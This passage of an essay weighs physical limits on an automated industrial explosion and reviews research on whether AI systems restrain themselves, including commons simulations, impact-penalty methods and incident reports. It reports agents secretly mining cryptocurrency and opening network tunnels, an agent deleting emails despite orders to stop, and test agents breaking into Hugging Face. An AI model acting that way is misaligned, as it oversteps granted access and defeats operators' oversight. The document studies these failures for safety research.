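A typical American solar farm yields 365 megawatt-hours per acre per year, or about 10 watts per square metre of land. At that rate, 20 TW would take

$$\frac{20\times10^{12}\ \text{W}}{10.3\ \text{W/m}^2}\approx1.9\times10^{12}\ \text{m}^2,$$

or 1.9 million square kilometres. This is roughly the area of Mexico, and the Sahara alone has more than four times as much room. After three doublings, the solar farms would need about as much land as all the world's crops, which cover around 16 million square kilometres.

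Binder's plastic film would yield about 40 watts per square metre, partly because it covers the ground without gaps. It would cover an area equal to the world's cropland after five doublings and all land after a little more than eight, when it would produce about 6,000 TW. Known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out once output reached about 100 TW, though manufacturers could extract iodine from seawater and might be able to do without caesium.

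Davidson and Hadshar guess that shortages won't stop the industrial explosion, because shortages have never capped economic growth before. A reader of the LessWrong version of *The Industrial Explosion* replied that for most of history people lived at the Malthusian limit, where population grows until food runs short. Both points seem right. Industry has usually found substitutes for scarce materials, but farming populations repeatedly ran short of land. Land covered by solar panels is also hard to replace.

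The machines could fill the deserts, float panels on the sea or switch to a different source of energy before taking cropland. But if the area they used doubled every 1.5 years, it would grow from the size of the Sahara to the size of all cropland in about 14 months. A rule protecting farmland would have to be in force before the deserts filled up.

### Heat

A machine economy could escape the shortage of land by using nuclear power, but it would still produce waste heat. The Earth already gets rid of the heat it absorbs from the Sun. Sunlight arrives at 1,361 watts per square metre, the planet blocks a disc of radius $R=6{,}371$ km, and it reflects just under 30% of what hits it. It therefore absorbs about

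$$0.705\times1{,}361\ \text{W/m}^2\times\pi R^2\approx1.22\times10^{17}\ \text{W},$$

or 122,000 TW. The figure for human energy use is less exact. Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*, an industry blog post, gives 20 TW, whereas Binder uses 18 TW. The difference hardly matters here, because it amounts to less than a sixth of a doubling.

After six doublings, energy use would be 1,280 TW, about 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is 2.5 watts per square metre, roughly equal to the extra heating from all human influence on the climate so far. Over time it would probably warm the planet by around 2°C, on top of the warming from carbon dioxide.

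Between twelve and thirteen doublings, waste heat would equal the absorbed sunlight, and the Earth would have to radiate twice as much energy. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the temperature at which the planet radiates to space would go from 255 K to

$$255\ \text{K}\times2^{1/4}\approx303\ \text{K}.$$

The Earth's radiating temperature would rise from −18°C to 30°C. The greenhouse effect currently keeps the ground about 33 degrees warmer than the radiating temperature. If that difference stayed the same, the average surface temperature would be about 63°C.

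Conditions would become unbearable much earlier. After a little more than nine doublings, waste heat would reach 10% of the absorbed sunlight, enough to warm the top hundred metres of the ocean by nearly 2°C a year at first. Judging by climate models, heating at about this level or somewhat above it would cause water vapour to trap heat faster than the planet could shed it, and the oceans would eventually evaporate.

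The table shows when growth would reach these points at two doubling times. The 30-year doubling time matches Energy Central's assumption that energy use keeps growing tenfold per century, and 1.5 years is Binder's figure for solar power with batteries. The heat rows assume that all the energy becomes new heat.

| Point reached | Energy use compared with today | Doublings | Years, at 1.5 per doubling | Years, at 30 per doubling |
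|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farms like today's equal the area of all cropland | 8 times | 3 | 4.5 | 90 |
| Plastic-film panels equal the area of all cropland | 32 times | 5 | 7.5 | 150 |
| Waste heat is 1% of absorbed sunlight | 64 times | 6 | 9 | 180 |
| Waste heat is 10% of absorbed sunlight | 610 times | 9.3 | 14 | 280 |
| Waste heat equals absorbed sunlight | 6,100 times | 12.6 | 19 | 380 |

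The slow first doubling in Binder's model would add about three years to the times in the faster column. Even so, heating would go from a problem like today's to a threat to the oceans in only about five years. The ocean also takes decades to warm fully, so measured temperatures would lag behind the machines' growth.

DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes a calculation in which energy use grows by 15% a year and reaches the Earth's thermal limit in 67 years. The growth rate is that of AI infrastructure, which uses a small part of the world's energy, so the 67-year figure holds only if all other energy use starts growing as fast. As the blog points out, the Earth would become uninhabitable long before energy use reached the limit.

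Power sources differ in how much heat they add for each watt of electricity. A nuclear plant, whether fission or fusion, typically turns about a third of its heat into electricity. It therefore adds about 3 watts of heat per watt of electricity, including the heat released when the electricity is used. A satellite that beams power to a receiver that converts 80% of it to electricity adds about 1.25 watts.

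Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground, so they add heat only to the extent that they are darker than what they cover. Suppose a site gets 200 watts of sunlight per square metre. A crop field that reflects 20% of it would absorb 160 watts. A panel that reflects 10% absorbs 180 watts and produces 40 watts of electricity. The panel adds 20 watts of heat for those 40 watts, or half a watt of heat per watt of electricity, which is a sixth as much as nuclear power adds.

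Bright desert is an exception. Sand that reflects 35% of sunlight absorbs 130 watts, so a panel on it adds 50 watts of heat, or 1.25 watts for each watt of electricity. That is no better than power from orbit. The machines would have a reason to put panels in deserts because people don't farm there, but panels also add the most heat there. The machines could offset some of this heat by making other surfaces more reflective.

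### Shade

Machines could keep most of their waste heat away from the Earth by using the power in orbit, for instance in data centres that radiate their heat into space. The Earth would then get less sunlight instead. At 30% efficiency, a panel in orbit produces about 408 watts per square metre, so 1 TW takes

$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{W}}{408\ \text{W/m}^2}\approx2.45\times10^{9}\ \text{m}^2,$$

or 2,450 square kilometres. The Earth's disc covers 127.5 million square kilometres, so even if all of these panels were between the Earth and the Sun, they would block only about 0.002% of its light.

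To dim the sunlight reaching the Earth by 1%, the machines would need about 1.3 million square kilometres of panels between the Earth and the Sun at all times. Those panels would produce around 520 TW, or 26 times the power people use now. The total area of panels in orbit would have to be larger, because a satellite in a low orbit spends well under half its time between the Earth and the Sun. Satellites that follow the line between day and night hardly shade the Earth.

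If each of SpaceX's proposed million satellites produced 100 kilowatts (an assumed figure), the fleet would supply 0.1 TW and cover about 245 square kilometres. It would have to double in size more than twelve times to dim the Sun by 1%. The loss of land would therefore become a danger before shade from satellites in Earth orbit does, unless the builders choose orbits that block a lot of light.

The cooling from shade could also cancel out the warming from waste heat. A 1% dimming removes about 1,220 TW of absorbed sunlight, almost as much as six doublings of energy use would add. Someone who monitored only the Earth's average temperature might notice neither. But to keep the temperature steady, the shade would have to grow along with the heat. After nine doublings it would have to block more than 8% of the sunlight, leaving less for crops.

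### Whether growth would get that far

All of these estimates assume that machines can do every job in production, which is the assumption most likely to be wrong. Commenting under the name djbinder, Binder says he assumes that researchers have already developed the AI and robots, and that the AI needs about as much computing power as a human brain is thought to use. He concedes that if it needed a thousand times more, growth could be much slower until costs fell. He also accepts that economists who predict slow growth may be right that full automation won't happen, but says this is a claim about technology rather than economics.

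In Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. By explosive growth they mean growth about ten times faster than today's. The main argument in favour is that labour is probably the only important input that can't grow along with the economy. They also list possible obstacles, including regulation, tasks that machines can't do, and the difficulty of accumulating land, energy and equipment quickly. Binder's tables cover equipment and energy well but don't cover how governments will respond.

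Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, focus on tasks that are slow to improve. If a product needs many different tasks, making most of them almost free doesn't help much once the remaining ones limit production. They call these remaining tasks weak links and argue that they would restrain a growth explosion. The paper is preliminary, and they warn that its numbers may change.

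Binder replies that workers who lose their other jobs could do the tasks that machines can't. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold, or about 4.3 doublings, before it ran short of workers. At that scale, solar farms of today's type would need more land than the world's crops, but waste heat would still be below 1% of absorbed sunlight. The 20-fold figure assumes that nearly everyone can learn the remaining tasks. While workers were still needed, they would earn wages and could strike, so people would keep some of the influence they lose in scenarios of full automation.

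Demand also limits growth. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is a little over three doublings. People might then want mansions or robot servants, but it is hard to see them wanting 64 times as much energy for themselves, let alone 6,000 times. Growth on that scale would need another source of demand, such as an arms race, an enormous amount of computing or an AI with an open-ended goal. The heat limit therefore matters most in scenarios where machines are no longer working mainly for people.

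Vasco Grilo made a more general criticism when he reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the EA Forum. He wrote that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is. This is fair, because an input-output table can show that factories could double in a year if machines ran them, but not that anyone will build the machines or let them operate freely. Still, calculating what is possible helps in deciding which limits to set in advance.

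### Whether anyone would hold back

Binder expects regulation to slow the explosion but probably not stop it. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another, and if the United States gave them up while China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from building or importing the technology. If an economy doubled every year, a two-year lead would mean four times the production, and much of that production could be weapons.

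He gives an example with two countries of equal size that could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. One reinvests everything it produces and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first country produces about twice as much. This makes a strong case against expecting a country to give up half its growth. However, protecting people might take much less than that. If the second country reinvested 95%, the first would be only

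$$e^{0.05\times0.8\times2}-1\approx8\%$$

ahead after two years, and about 50% ahead after ten. A country might accept that to keep its farmland, especially if it already had enough weapons to deter an attack. As with Greenblatt's short delay, this restraint is cheap only if a rival can't use a small lead to win everything.

Binder's claim that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere is also less convincing for that economy's early years. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, and their makers depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. While this lasts, a few governments could limit who gets the chips, much as Texas could hold back data centres that needed its grid. They would lose this control once other countries had automated factories that could make advanced chips.

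Heat is a harder problem than farmland because no country can protect itself alone. A country that keeps its fields can still feed people when its neighbours cover theirs with panels, but limiting its own waste heat won't stop it getting hotter if its neighbours release more than the planet can safely shed. Governments would need a treaty like the Montreal Protocol, and they would have the advantage that large power plants and their heat are easy to see from space. However, if energy use doubled every 1.5 years, it would grow about 400-fold in the 13 years that treaty took, so governments would have to agree on a limit before this growth began.

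## Do current AI systems pursue goals at others' expense?

Limits on land or heat would be easier to enforce if the machines already tended to restrain themselves. There are three kinds of evidence on whether they would. Researchers have let language models manage simulated resources, such as fish or stored electricity. A few AI agents (models that act through software tools instead of only answering questions) have used real computers in ways nobody had allowed. Robotics researchers have tested whether the models that control robots recognise physical dangers.

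The simulations show how a model treats a resource over many steps, but they involve no machinery and no real people go hungry. The incidents were real, but they affected only computer systems, and their causes are partly unclear. The robot tests cover physical harm, but mostly harm that could happen in a kitchen.

### Sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation that tests whether AI agents can share a resource without using it up. In its fishery, five copies of the same model fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double in number, up to the lake's limit. The agents can therefore take 50 tons a month (10 tons each) indefinitely, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses for good. In two other versions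 with the same arithmetic, shepherds share a pasture and factory owners share a river that their production pollutes.

Each model played 15 times, and a run succeeded if the resource lasted 12 months. GPT-4o succeeded in 53% of its runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47%, GPT-4 Turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 7%. Eight other models never succeeded, and most of them used up the resource in the first month.

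An agent that helps empty the lake immediately gets about 20 tons, whereas one that fishes sustainably gets 120 tons over the year. The models that failed were therefore hurting themselves as much as anyone else. Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their choices. Agents did much better when the prompt included a statement that if everyone takes more than a certain amount, there will be less next month (reprinted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, 2025).

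In a variation that comes closer to real indifference, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a fifth joined them with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The success rate fell from 53% to 33%. In one of the successful runs, the newcomer took a lot at first, but the others persuaded it to take less. This fits the view that the danger comes from an economy of machines, where one careless participant can ruin a resource for everyone, but it also shows that the others can sometimes restrain that participant.

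People seem to be better than language models at preserving a shared resource. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) found that in a similar game about picking apples, human groups usually left some apples so that more could grow, while groups of language models picked everything within 250 steps. When people then played a harder version with slower regrowth, they kept the game going for 1,000 steps.

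### A shared energy reserve

GPT-4o is now an old model, but newer ones have similar trouble. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. Four copies of one model each manage the electricity of one user, who needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and has 7.25 kWh left over from the day. Together they are 11 kWh short each night and can draw this from a shared reserve. If the reserve holds $S$ and its capacity is $K$, it refills each day by

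$$rS\left(1-\frac{S}{K}\right),$$

which is largest, at $rK/4$, when the reserve is half full. The researchers changed only the refill rate $r$.

The table gives the average share by which the reserve fell short of half full over 24 rounds. Zero means it was never less than half full.

| Most the reserve can refill per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
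| 11.00 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10.00 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

The agents preserved the reserve as long as it could supply everything they needed. At the slowest refill rate, they effectively emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. They could have avoided this by each using about $(11-9.17)/4\approx0.46$ kWh less per night, under 5% of their demand. The prompt included a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity, but the agents' only goal was to keep their own electricity running, and they couldn't talk to each other.

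Selfishness alone doesn't explain the result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely selfish agents who planned ahead would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before, but at 90% they would drain it much as the models did. The models therefore behaved as if they were impatient, although the researchers say that poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills could produce the same behavior. More reasoning cut Gemini's shortfall from 0.455 to 0.102 but made no clear difference to the other two models.

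Greenblatt gave impatience as one reason an AI's slight regard for humans might not save them. But two of these models are small, cheap versions, and all of them were draining a reserve they needed themselves. These experiments didn't test the harder case, in which a machine can do without the resource and people can't.

### Voting on who has to go

A firm in a real economy could ask for a law. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) added lawmaking to the GovSim fishery and tested eight newer models. The agents write laws as short programs and vote on them, and any law that passes takes effect automatically. Each of the five agents needs 7 units of fish per round (35 for the group) and starves if it runs out of both fish and savings. A run succeeds if it lasts 12 rounds and nobody starves.

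| Sustainable catch, against 35 needed | Successful runs without laws | Successful runs with laws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Falls to 32.5 | 2 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Falls to 28 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |

Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, though the difference could be due to chance after correction for multiple comparisons. They hardly helped when fish were scarce. A catch of 28 units can feed four agents, so expelling one member early would have saved the rest. The agents often proposed laws that expelled someone, but almost always voted them down when a preview showed who would be expelled.

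Rehm then took one such law and changed what the voters saw. Approval depended heavily on when the expulsion would happen:

| | Victim named | Victim not named |
|---|---|---|
| Expelled immediately | 9% | 15% |
| Expelled in a later round | 33% | 55% |

The voters understood that the law would expel someone. When the expulsion was delayed and the victim unnamed, two thirds of them mentioned it in their reasons. When fish were very scarce, they approved this law about as often as a similar one that expelled nobody.

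Expelling a member is a means of saving fish, not a side effect. Side effects usually come later and affect people who aren't mentioned in any plan, such as families in a country that imports grain. If models object mainly to immediate harm to a named victim, their concern for others would do little to protect those families. On more than 90% of ballots, the voter also reported an ethical concern, which is a small example of understanding a harm without caring enough to prevent it.

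Other results are more encouraging. When the group started with 100 units in a common fund, the agents almost stopped proposing expulsions. At the lowest catch, they succeeded in 11 of 40 runs, and all five members survived in ten of those. This is roughly what Christiano would predict, since the models mostly spared each other when they had enough to do so. There is also some support for relying on ordinary institutions. Telling voters that expulsion required a documented violation and a prior warning cut approval for expelling another agent by 28 percentage points, compared with only 10 points for telling them that the victim would die.

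However, the models' preferences were very unstable. When fish were very scarce, adding one sentence about duty to the community made agents accept their own expulsion 91% of the time, while adding one about self-interest lowered this to 2.5%. It would be hard to predict confidently from such preferences how a future AI will treat people. Also, the victims were other AI agents, and a model might treat people differently.

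### Models that don't stop at enough

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether models stop when they have enough of something. They gave two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, several simple tasks, with ten 100-step runs per model on each task. Both models could usually keep one quantity near its target while it drifted up and down at random.

When the models had to manage two quantities, they often pushed one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both close to 100 for about 40 steps, then kept adding to one until it was 227 too high. In another, it added more each time, and the quantity ended almost 11,000 too high. On the second-to-last step, the model gained 325 points for what it added and lost about 110,000 for being above the target, though it could see both scores.

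Another task gives a model ten units per step to divide between two goals. Each goal has diminishing returns, so an even split is best. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided the units fairly evenly at first, but from the eleventh step on it put all of them into one goal. By the formulas in *BioBlue*, its last ten units added about 0.9 points to its score, while the imbalance subtracted 460.

This looks like the behaviour Yudkowsky expects of an AI with an open-ended goal, even though the instructions set a bounded one. But the models were doing badly by their own score, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that they may just have been copying their own recent answers. A pump controller with this fault would empty an aquifer without having a goal of getting more water, and it would have no particular reason to resist being switched off. A circuit breaker of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend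 should catch the fault within a few steps.

The examples can't show how common the fault is, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose them to illustrate types of failure and didn't publish overall rates. Some runs went well from start to finish. Both models date from 2024.

### Mining cryptocurrency and breaking into Hugging Face

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how an AI agent called ROME took real resources while its developers were training it by reinforcement learning. The agent had tools that let it run programs on their servers. Firewall alerts showed that the servers were probing an internal network and producing traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker, but when they compared the alert times with their training records, they found that the agent had started the programs responsible.

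An AI agent used some of the graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency, which left less computing power for training. It also opened a connection from inside the network to an outside computer, a kind of connection that can let someone get past the firewall. Nobody had asked it to do either, and neither was necessary for its tasks.

The developers call these actions "instrumental side effects", a term that combines means to a goal with by-products of pursuing it. The mining wasn't a means to the assigned task, because the task didn't need it. Nor was it a by-product of doing the task, as dry wells are a by-product of irrigation. The loss of computing power was a side effect of the mining, but the reason for the mining is unknown. The incident fits the theory of instrumental convergence, which predicts that an agent would seek money and computing power. The incident would be much stronger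 evidence for the theory if the agent had then used the money for something.

Krueger (2026), in a Fortune opinion piece titled *Rogue AI is already here*, also says the cause is unknown, despite what he calls a "confusing tweet" from the researchers. He counts the mining as one of three incidents in three weeks. In another, an agent deleted a Meta safety director's emails in bulk and ignored her repeated orders to stop. In the third, an agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code, so the harm was aimed at him rather than a side effect. Krueger, who founded a nonprofit that opposes the race to superintelligence, calls this a pattern. But *Let It Flow* came out in December 2025, so the mining was probably months old by the time he wrote. A list of failures also doesn't show how often agents behave well.

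In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. The break-in was therefore a means to the agents' goal, much like o1-preview's use of a control interface that testers had left open in the earlier security test, but this time the agents' actions affected an outside company.

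Both cases suggest that agents may not stay within the limits their developers set. They also partly support the view that ordinary engineering can deal with the problem. A standard firewall detected ROME's behaviour, and the developers then wrote new training examples to discourage it. But many rivers and aquifers have no monitoring comparable to the detailed traffic records that computer networks keep.

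### Robots and hazards nobody mentioned

Collision sensors can stop a robot arm from hitting someone, but they won't stop it from putting a plastic bowl on a hot stove. The robot has to recognise the danger without being told. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests this kind of common sense. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the benchmark, along with written rules for robots, called constitutions, that a program can revise automatically to bring a model's judgements closer to people's.

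Some of the benchmark's questions come from records of real injuries. Models are scored on the share of their yes-or-no answers that agree with human judgement. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that Google's robot model and its general-purpose model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did about equally well. Google describes both as having a strong understanding of physical safety. A newer version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, adds rarer injuries, videos and tasks that involve a robot's physical limits. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), models must judge how severe a risk is and what an action would lead to. Google's robots also have separate safety systems for things like collisions, so Google doesn't rely on the model's judgement alone.

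Answering questions about danger is easier for an AI system than avoiding it while doing a job. *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (2025) gives the example of a simulated robot told to "cook some food". The robot completes the task and the simulator records a success, but the robot leaves a fire hazard behind. The hazard is a side effect because the meal would be just as good without it.

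*SafeAgentBench* (2024) tested robots controlled by language models in a simulated home. Even the best agents at the time had trouble refusing hazardous tasks. Giving an agent a better language model improved its planning but made hardly any difference to its awareness of danger, so more capable robots weren't automatically safer. This is less alarming than the simulated traffic experiment, in which larger networks did worse. The result may not hold for the much stronger models released since.

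These tests don't cover most of the harms in the larger scenarios, so a robot could get a perfect score and still contribute to them. A fire hazard is in the same room as the robot and can hurt someone that day. A robot that always turns off the stove could still keep installing solar panels on cropland, since no single panel is dangerous. Detecting that kind of harm would require testing the system that decides where the panels go.

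### Accidents or wrong goals

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI failures look more like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like a mess. They had models attempt the same task repeatedly and split the error into two parts. For a numerical answer $x$ with average $\bar{x}$ and correct value $x^*$, the standard way to do this is

$$\text{average squared error}=\underbrace{(\bar{x}-x^*)^2}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\text{average of }(x-\bar{x})^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

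Bias is error that the model repeats every time, and variance is error that changes from one attempt to the next. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Suppose an AI decides how much water a farm may pump from an aquifer each year, and rain replaces 4 million cubic metres a year. An AI that always allows 9 million has a squared error of 25, all of it bias, and will empty the aquifer. One that allows 0 half the time and 8 million the other half has a squared error of 16, all of it variance. The crops will fail in the years without pumping, but the aquifer will last because the average amount pumped equals what rain replaces.

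Hägele and colleagues found that, in every task and leading model they measured, failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. The effect of making models larger varied between experiments, so they doubt that size alone will remove the incoherence. Their result is evidence against expecting today's models to pursue a hidden goal steadily over a long job, as a machine building a Dyson swarm would have to. It fits Levin's description of AI systems that defy people because of something like a hallucination. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which developers might have trained specifically to be persistent.

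The measure is also limited because it is variance's share of the error, so it can rise while both bias and variance get worse. In a hypothetical example, a short task has a bias of 1 and a variance of 1, so incoherence is 50%. A longer task has a bias of 4 and a variance of 16, so incoherence rises to 80%, even though the bias, which is the repeated error, is also four times as large.

A model could pursue a different wrong goal in each attempt, and averaging the attempts would then make it look incoherent and hide how single-mindedly it pursued each goal. Something like this happened in *BioBlue*, where models sometimes pursued one quantity to excess and sometimes the other. Pihlakas and Kuriakose reject the explanation that their models merely became incoherent, because the failures followed regular patterns.

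The result for the energy reserve differs from what Hägele and colleagues measured on long tasks. At the slowest refill rate, an ideal group would have had no shortfall. Applying the formula to each model's ten runs gives these shares.

| Model | Average shortfall | Standard deviation | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.394 | 0.115 | 8% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.455 | 0.110 | 6% |
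| Grok-4.3 | 0.576 | 0.018 | 0.1% |

Almost all of this error is bias. That doesn't prove the models had a wrong goal, because a model that misunderstands how the reserve refills would also make the same mistake every time. But engineers usually deal with random faults by adding backups, and a backup wouldn't have helped here because all ten groups of Grok agents emptied the reserve.

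## Can a machine be built to limit its own side effects?

Backups can't fix a mistake that every copy of a machine makes, so some researchers have tried to build restraint into the machine's goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room when a vase of water is in the way. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot will knock it over if that saves even a little time.

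The designers could subtract points for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every accident in advance. Amodei and colleagues therefore discussed penalising change in general. They expected side effects to be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. This assumption is reasonable for an office but less so for an acidifying ocean, where people want a large change.

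### Putting a number on impact

An impact measure is a number that represents how much an action changes the world. Designers subtract it from the machine's reward. They have to decide what to compare, what baseline to compare it with, and how much weight to give the result.

One simple measure of side effects is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. But a broken vase can't be restored, so a robot that breaks one gets the maximum penalty and can break 99 more without further penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) fixed this with a measure called relative reachability, which averages how much harder it becomes to reach each situation the robot could bring about. Breaking 100 vases rules out many more situations than breaking one, so the penalty is larger. The robot can still make an omelette, because the reward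 for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces situations with goals. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the machine's new reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ as

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|.$$

Here $R$ is the ordinary reward and $\lambda$ is the weight. There are $n$ other goals, and $Q_i$ is how well the machine could do at goal $i$ after taking the action, or after doing nothing ($\varnothing$). These goals don't have to include what people care about, because an action that ruins what people care about will hopefully affect many other goals too. In Turner's small test worlds, five random goals were enough.

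Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot has to install solar panels at a house, and that its other goals are growing vegetables, keeping bees and repairing the roof. If it does nothing, it could later score 12, 12 and 8 on these other goals. If it paves the garden for panels, it could score 0, 0 and 8, an average change of 8. If it puts the panels on the house and garage roofs, it could score 12, 12 and 5, an average change of 1. For the installation itself, it scores 10 if it paves the garden and 7 if it uses the roofs.

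| Weight $\lambda$ | Paving, $10-8\lambda$ | Rooftops, $7-\lambda$ | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.4 | 6.8 | Pave the garden |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | Use the rooftops |
| 5 | −30 | 2 | Use the rooftops |
| 8 | −54 | −1 | Do nothing |

The robot paves at weights below $3/7$, uses the rooftops from there up to 7, and does nothing above 7.

This range is wide, but it depends on the rooftops having a much smaller impact than paving. If their impact were 5, the robot would use them only at weights between 1 and 1.4. If it were 6, no weight would make the robot use them, because it would pave at weights below 1.25 and do nothing at weights above that.

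Turner suggests starting with a high weight on the side-effect penalty and lowering it until the machine does its job. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) warns that the range of useful weights can be so narrow that designers miss it, and the machine goes from doing nothing to doing harm. There may also be no harmless option, in which case setting the weight means deciding in advance how much harm to accept to get the job done. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) gives the example of a robot that can't push a box across a rug without dirtying the rug.

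### What to compare the result with

The most obvious baseline is the world as it was when the robot started, but this penalizes the robot for changes that people make, which gives it a reason to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Robots using relative reachability or attainable utility penalties took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it.

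Another baseline is what would have happened if the robot had never acted. In a second test, the robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the robot the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as an impact. With most versions of the penalty, the robot took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and then put the vase back. Such a penalty would also give an AI that cleaned up a river a reason to pollute it again.

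AUP avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, but this also removes the reason to undo bad effects. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping, letting in wind that may knock over a vase in the hall. The robot receives the whole penalty when it opens the door, and closing it does not reduce that penalty.

Doing nothing isn't always safe, either. A robot driving on a winding road would crash if it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such a robot would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, if a city would go dark without the AI that runs its power grid, a penalty for losses alone wouldn't stop the AI from cutting off one neighbourhood. AUP could be even worse here, because it penalises any difference from the baseline, including keeping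 the lights on.

Krakovna and colleagues' robots behaved well in all three main tests when they used the best combinations of measure and baseline. But the researchers tried several weights for each penalty and kept the one that did best on a score hidden from the robot, which included the side effects, as Laidlaw and colleagues did in the simulated traffic. Designers who already had such a score could give it to the machine instead of a penalty.

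### SafeLife

The best-known test of AUP in a more complicated setting, from 2020, used SafeLife, a video game based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves among them and earns points for building grey patterns or removing red cells. Nobody tells it that the green patterns matter, and its side effects are the changes it causes in them. Many of these patterns are fragile, and a small disturbance can spread.

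Turner compared AUP with an ordinary agent that had the same training method but no penalty.

| Task | Reward compared with the ordinary agent | Side effects compared with the ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns (easy) | Slightly higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

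These results are better than they may look, because AUP used only one other goal, which a program generated from random exploration. Turner also adjusted the settings only on the easy task, then used them on the rest. An agent with a cruder penalty, for any change from the starting state, did less damage than AUP in two of the tasks but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, it usually earned nothing.

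Agents trained with AUP still did a lot of damage, and Turner tested them in the levels they had trained on. When he raised the weight far enough, the agent stopped moving, as the solar robot did at weights above 7.

A SafeLife level is also far simpler than a city. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that existing impact measures suit only fairly simple settings such as grid worlds, because they require someone to observe the state of the environment. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP's penalty to language-model agents, using scores from several overseers instead of other goals. The penalty's weight rises after each failure and falls after safe actions, so designers don't have to guess it, but somebody has to notice the failures. If a toxin took three years to reach people's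 wells, the weight would keep falling during those years.

### Harms that don't limit the machine

AUP measures what the machine can still do, which may have little to do with what people can still do. The AI with the battery factories could fill a town with carbon monoxide and still be able to pursue most other goals, because its robots don't breathe. Its designers could add people's health to the list of goals, but AUP could still miss harm to anything the list leaves out.

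Greater ability can make this worse. Suppose the solar robot becomes so fast that it could tear up the paving and replant the garden in an afternoon. Paving might then lower its possible score only from 12 to 11 for vegetables and from 12 to 10 for bees. The impact of paving falls from 8 to 1, the same as for the rooftops, and the robot paves at every weight below 10. The family still loses its garden, because the robot could replant it but may never do so.

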